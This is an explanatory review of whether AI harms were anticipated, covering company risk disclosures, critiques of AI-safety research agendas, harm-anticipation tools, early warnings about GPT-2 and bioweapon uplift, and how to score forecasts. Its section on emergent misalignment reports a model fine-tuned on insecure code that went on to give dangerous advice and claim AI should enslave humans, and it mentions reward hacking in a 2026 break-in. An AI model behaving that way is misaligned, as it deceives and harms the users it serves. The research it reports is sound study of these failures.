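Dated statements by the company responsible help show whether a warning came before a harm. American law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used these filings to study 1,901 AI incidents. Language models did most of the work of sorting both the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 kinds of risk.

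In 45% of the incidents, the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. In another 5% it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in the remaining 50% it had not disclosed it by its next filing. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, and its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that kind of harm. In the same month, changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in its filings.

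Companies had disclosed the relevant risk before 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but before only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

Some matches happen by chance, because a company that lists many kinds of risk will match many incidents. To account for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the kinds of harm among each company's incidents in the same year. The filings still matched 54% of system failures after shuffling, so the actual rate of 62% is only slightly better than chance.

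Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, partly because it had long warned investors about crashes involving driver assistance. Meta had done so before 41% of its incidents. A disclosure is good evidence that a company knew of a risk, because the company wrote it. The lack of a disclosure is much weaker evidence that it didn't know, because a company may foresee a harm and consider it too small to matter to investors. The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

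### Research problems and real accidents

Raji and Dobbe compared real accidents with three of the problems listed in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They argue that the accidents had more to do with engineering practice and how people used the safeguards than with the technical problems researchers had described.

One of the three problems was safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. Uber and Tesla were both collecting data on public roads to improve their software, but a better theory of exploration would not have fixed the weak safeguards against inattention that led to the Tempe and Williston crashes.

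Another problem was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when checking its work often is impractical. Raji and Dobbe's example is an IBM Watson tool for recommending cancer treatments, in which a Texas cancer centre invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained the tool on guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general, doctors did not trust it enough to use it on patients, and the project closed. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some medical tasks, such as finding patterns in genetic data, suit machine learning better.

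The third problem was negative side effects, which researchers had mostly treated as unintended. Raji and Dobbe object that companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it because other people bear it. They discuss a lawsuit over a contest in which Netflix used customers' viewing records to improve its recommendations. The harm to privacy came from how Netflix improved its model rather than from what the model later did.

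Their argument is convincing for the two car crashes, where investigators reached much the same conclusion. But a few chosen cases can't show what causes most accidents, and the 2016 paper proposed research topics rather than predicting which accidents would come first. The paper has also proved more relevant than this criticism suggests, because reward hacking, one of its topics, played a large part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although poor engineering practice contributed both to that incident and to Anthropic's.

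### Failures of imagination

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) use the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's phrase "failures of imagination" to explain why developers miss harms that look obvious later. They read 35 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in the year it began asking authors to discuss possible harms.

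Many authors treated a technical advance as a benefit in itself or left the risks to whoever applied their work. One paper predicted that a failure of its method would not cause "any negative ethical or societal consequences". Boyarskaya and colleagues think even well-researched checklists can make the problem worse by limiting which harms people consider. They recommend thinking about everyone a system could affect, including people who never use it, and consulting those people.

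Developers could often have foreseen a harm because a similar one had already happened. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) lists several failures that happened more than once. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as being about primates in 2021. Four years after Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay for using offensive language, a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab used it too. Meta and Scatter Lab could have used news coverage of the earlier failures to decide what to test for.

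Feffer and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey in which more than half of the machine-learning practitioners reported finding serious problems only after releasing a system. The survey was about fairness, so the share may differ for other kinds of harm.

### Tools for anticipating harm

Researchers have built tools to help developers think of more harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) lists the people a system might affect and the ways it might fail, and combines them into short scenarios. A scenario might describe a job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects, and end with "you may be harmed because...". Paid participants and the language model GPT-3 then complete the sentence.

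People and GPT-3 produced 4,113 examples of possible harms across five applications, and the researchers judged only 7% of them not meaningful. An example counted as meaningful if it made sense, described a harm and fitted the application, even if the harm was unlikely. People and GPT-3 together covered more kinds of harm than either did alone. For a system that monitors workplace messages, they found about 19 kinds per affected group, compared with about 14 from each source.

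*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that shows developers news of past incidents and suggests possible harms while they write instructions for a language model. The 42 participants, all from Google, listed harms before and after using a written guide or one of two versions of the tool. Afterwards, people who had used the tool thought of 2.4 or 3.0 more harms on their own, depending on the version. Those who had used the guide did not improve.

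Seven raters found no significant change in how likely or severe the harms were, but they barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real improvement. They also suggest that experienced people struggle to agree on which harms are likely, which is a more serious problem for predicting harms.

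*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a more recent tool that searches 2,034 past incidents for those most relevant to a new product. For an email marketing service, the tool returned a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while a simpler text search returned one in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous challenge.

GPT-4o preferred the tool's suggestions to the simpler search's in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% when the products were newer than the tool's training data. GPT-4o had also rated the examples used to train the tool, so these results partly measure whether the tool learned GPT-4o's preferences, though human judgments agreed with GPT-4o's in 86% of the 50 comparisons checked. In a separate study, 21 users rated their own risk assessments more highly after using the tool, but the study had no control group.

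These results show that tools can help people think of more harms and find relevant precedents. To measure how well the tools predict harms, researchers would need to apply them to products as they were several years ago and check whether the top suggestions included what later went wrong. They would have to use a language model trained before those events, because a newer one might have been trained on reports of them.

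### Alarms that were false or early

Researchers who start with recorded harms will miss warnings about harms that never happened. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

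OpenAI's warning about the misuse of GPT-2 looks wrong for that model, because no obvious wave of harm followed once the full version was freely available. Delaying the release may have helped by giving people time to prepare, but nobody can test that. The warning was early for language models in general, since by 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found hundreds of sites full of AI-written articles. OpenAI had foreseen the kind of misuse but underestimated how good or how easy to use a model would have to be before many people misused it.

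Developers have also warned that chatbots might help amateurs make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would provide such help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested AI assistance in a real laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without help from AI models available in mid-2025. About 5% of the novices with AI help completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

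This is evidence that those models gave beginners less practical help than some people had feared. But only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. People with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences were also not statistically significant. Newer models might also help more than the ones tested.

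Anthropic may still have been right to take precautions, because a safeguard against a catastrophic harm can be worthwhile even when the harm probably won't happen. But if developers repeatedly warn of harms that don't occur, people may stop listening to them.

### A surprise from insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure that researchers had largely not expected. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The trained model then answered some questions unrelated to programming with dangerous advice or with claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

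They also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which users explained that they needed it for a computer-security class. That model did not give the disturbing answers, so the code alone can't explain the result. A plausible explanation is that the first model learned from the original examples to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users, and carried this behaviour into other conversations.

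Before announcing their findings, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The other researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They didn't know which results were real, so hindsight bias couldn't have affected their ratings much.

The failure was less surprising in broad terms, since most researchers would have agreed that harmful training data might have harmful effects. But until the paper appeared, a company training a model to write code had no specific reason to check the model's answers about history or marriage. Because researchers found the failure in a laboratory, other developers got a published warning without anyone having to be hurt first.

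### Why a complete list predicts little

By November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository listed 1,725 risks, up from the 967 that Rao and colleagues used. Almost any future AI harm will resemble something on a list that long, so a resemblance doesn't mean that anyone predicted the harm in a useful way.

Suppose a safety team has a list of 1,000 possible harms and can guard against only ten. Over the next year, 20 of the 1,000 happen. The list contained all 20, but if the team picks its ten at random, it will guard against 0.2 of them on average. Now suppose a forecaster names ten harms and five of them happen. The forecaster missed 15, but a team that used the forecast would guard against five, 25 times as many as by picking at random.

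How well the companies appear to have predicted harms depends on how broadly the risks are defined. Allmendinger and colleagues assessed the same filings at three levels of detail. With 24 kinds of risk, companies had failed to disclose the relevant kind in 50% of incidents. The figure fell to 42% with seven broader categories, and to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted.

The share of incidents with no matching disclosure in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have got better at anticipating harm, but the share would also fall if their lawyers just listed more risks. Only about 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the specific technology, product or harm involved, so the filings show little sign that companies learned from particular failures.

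A forecast needs a probability and a deadline to be testable. A common way to score one is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a harm that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. If a forecaster gives a harm a 90% chance within two years and it happens, the error is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If the forecast had been 20%, the error would be 0.64. A warning that something "could happen" can't be scored this way because it fits either result. The model cards, company filings and lists of suggested harms mostly contain warnings like this. The 2020 ranking of AI crimes was more useful because participants had to decide which dangers mattered less.
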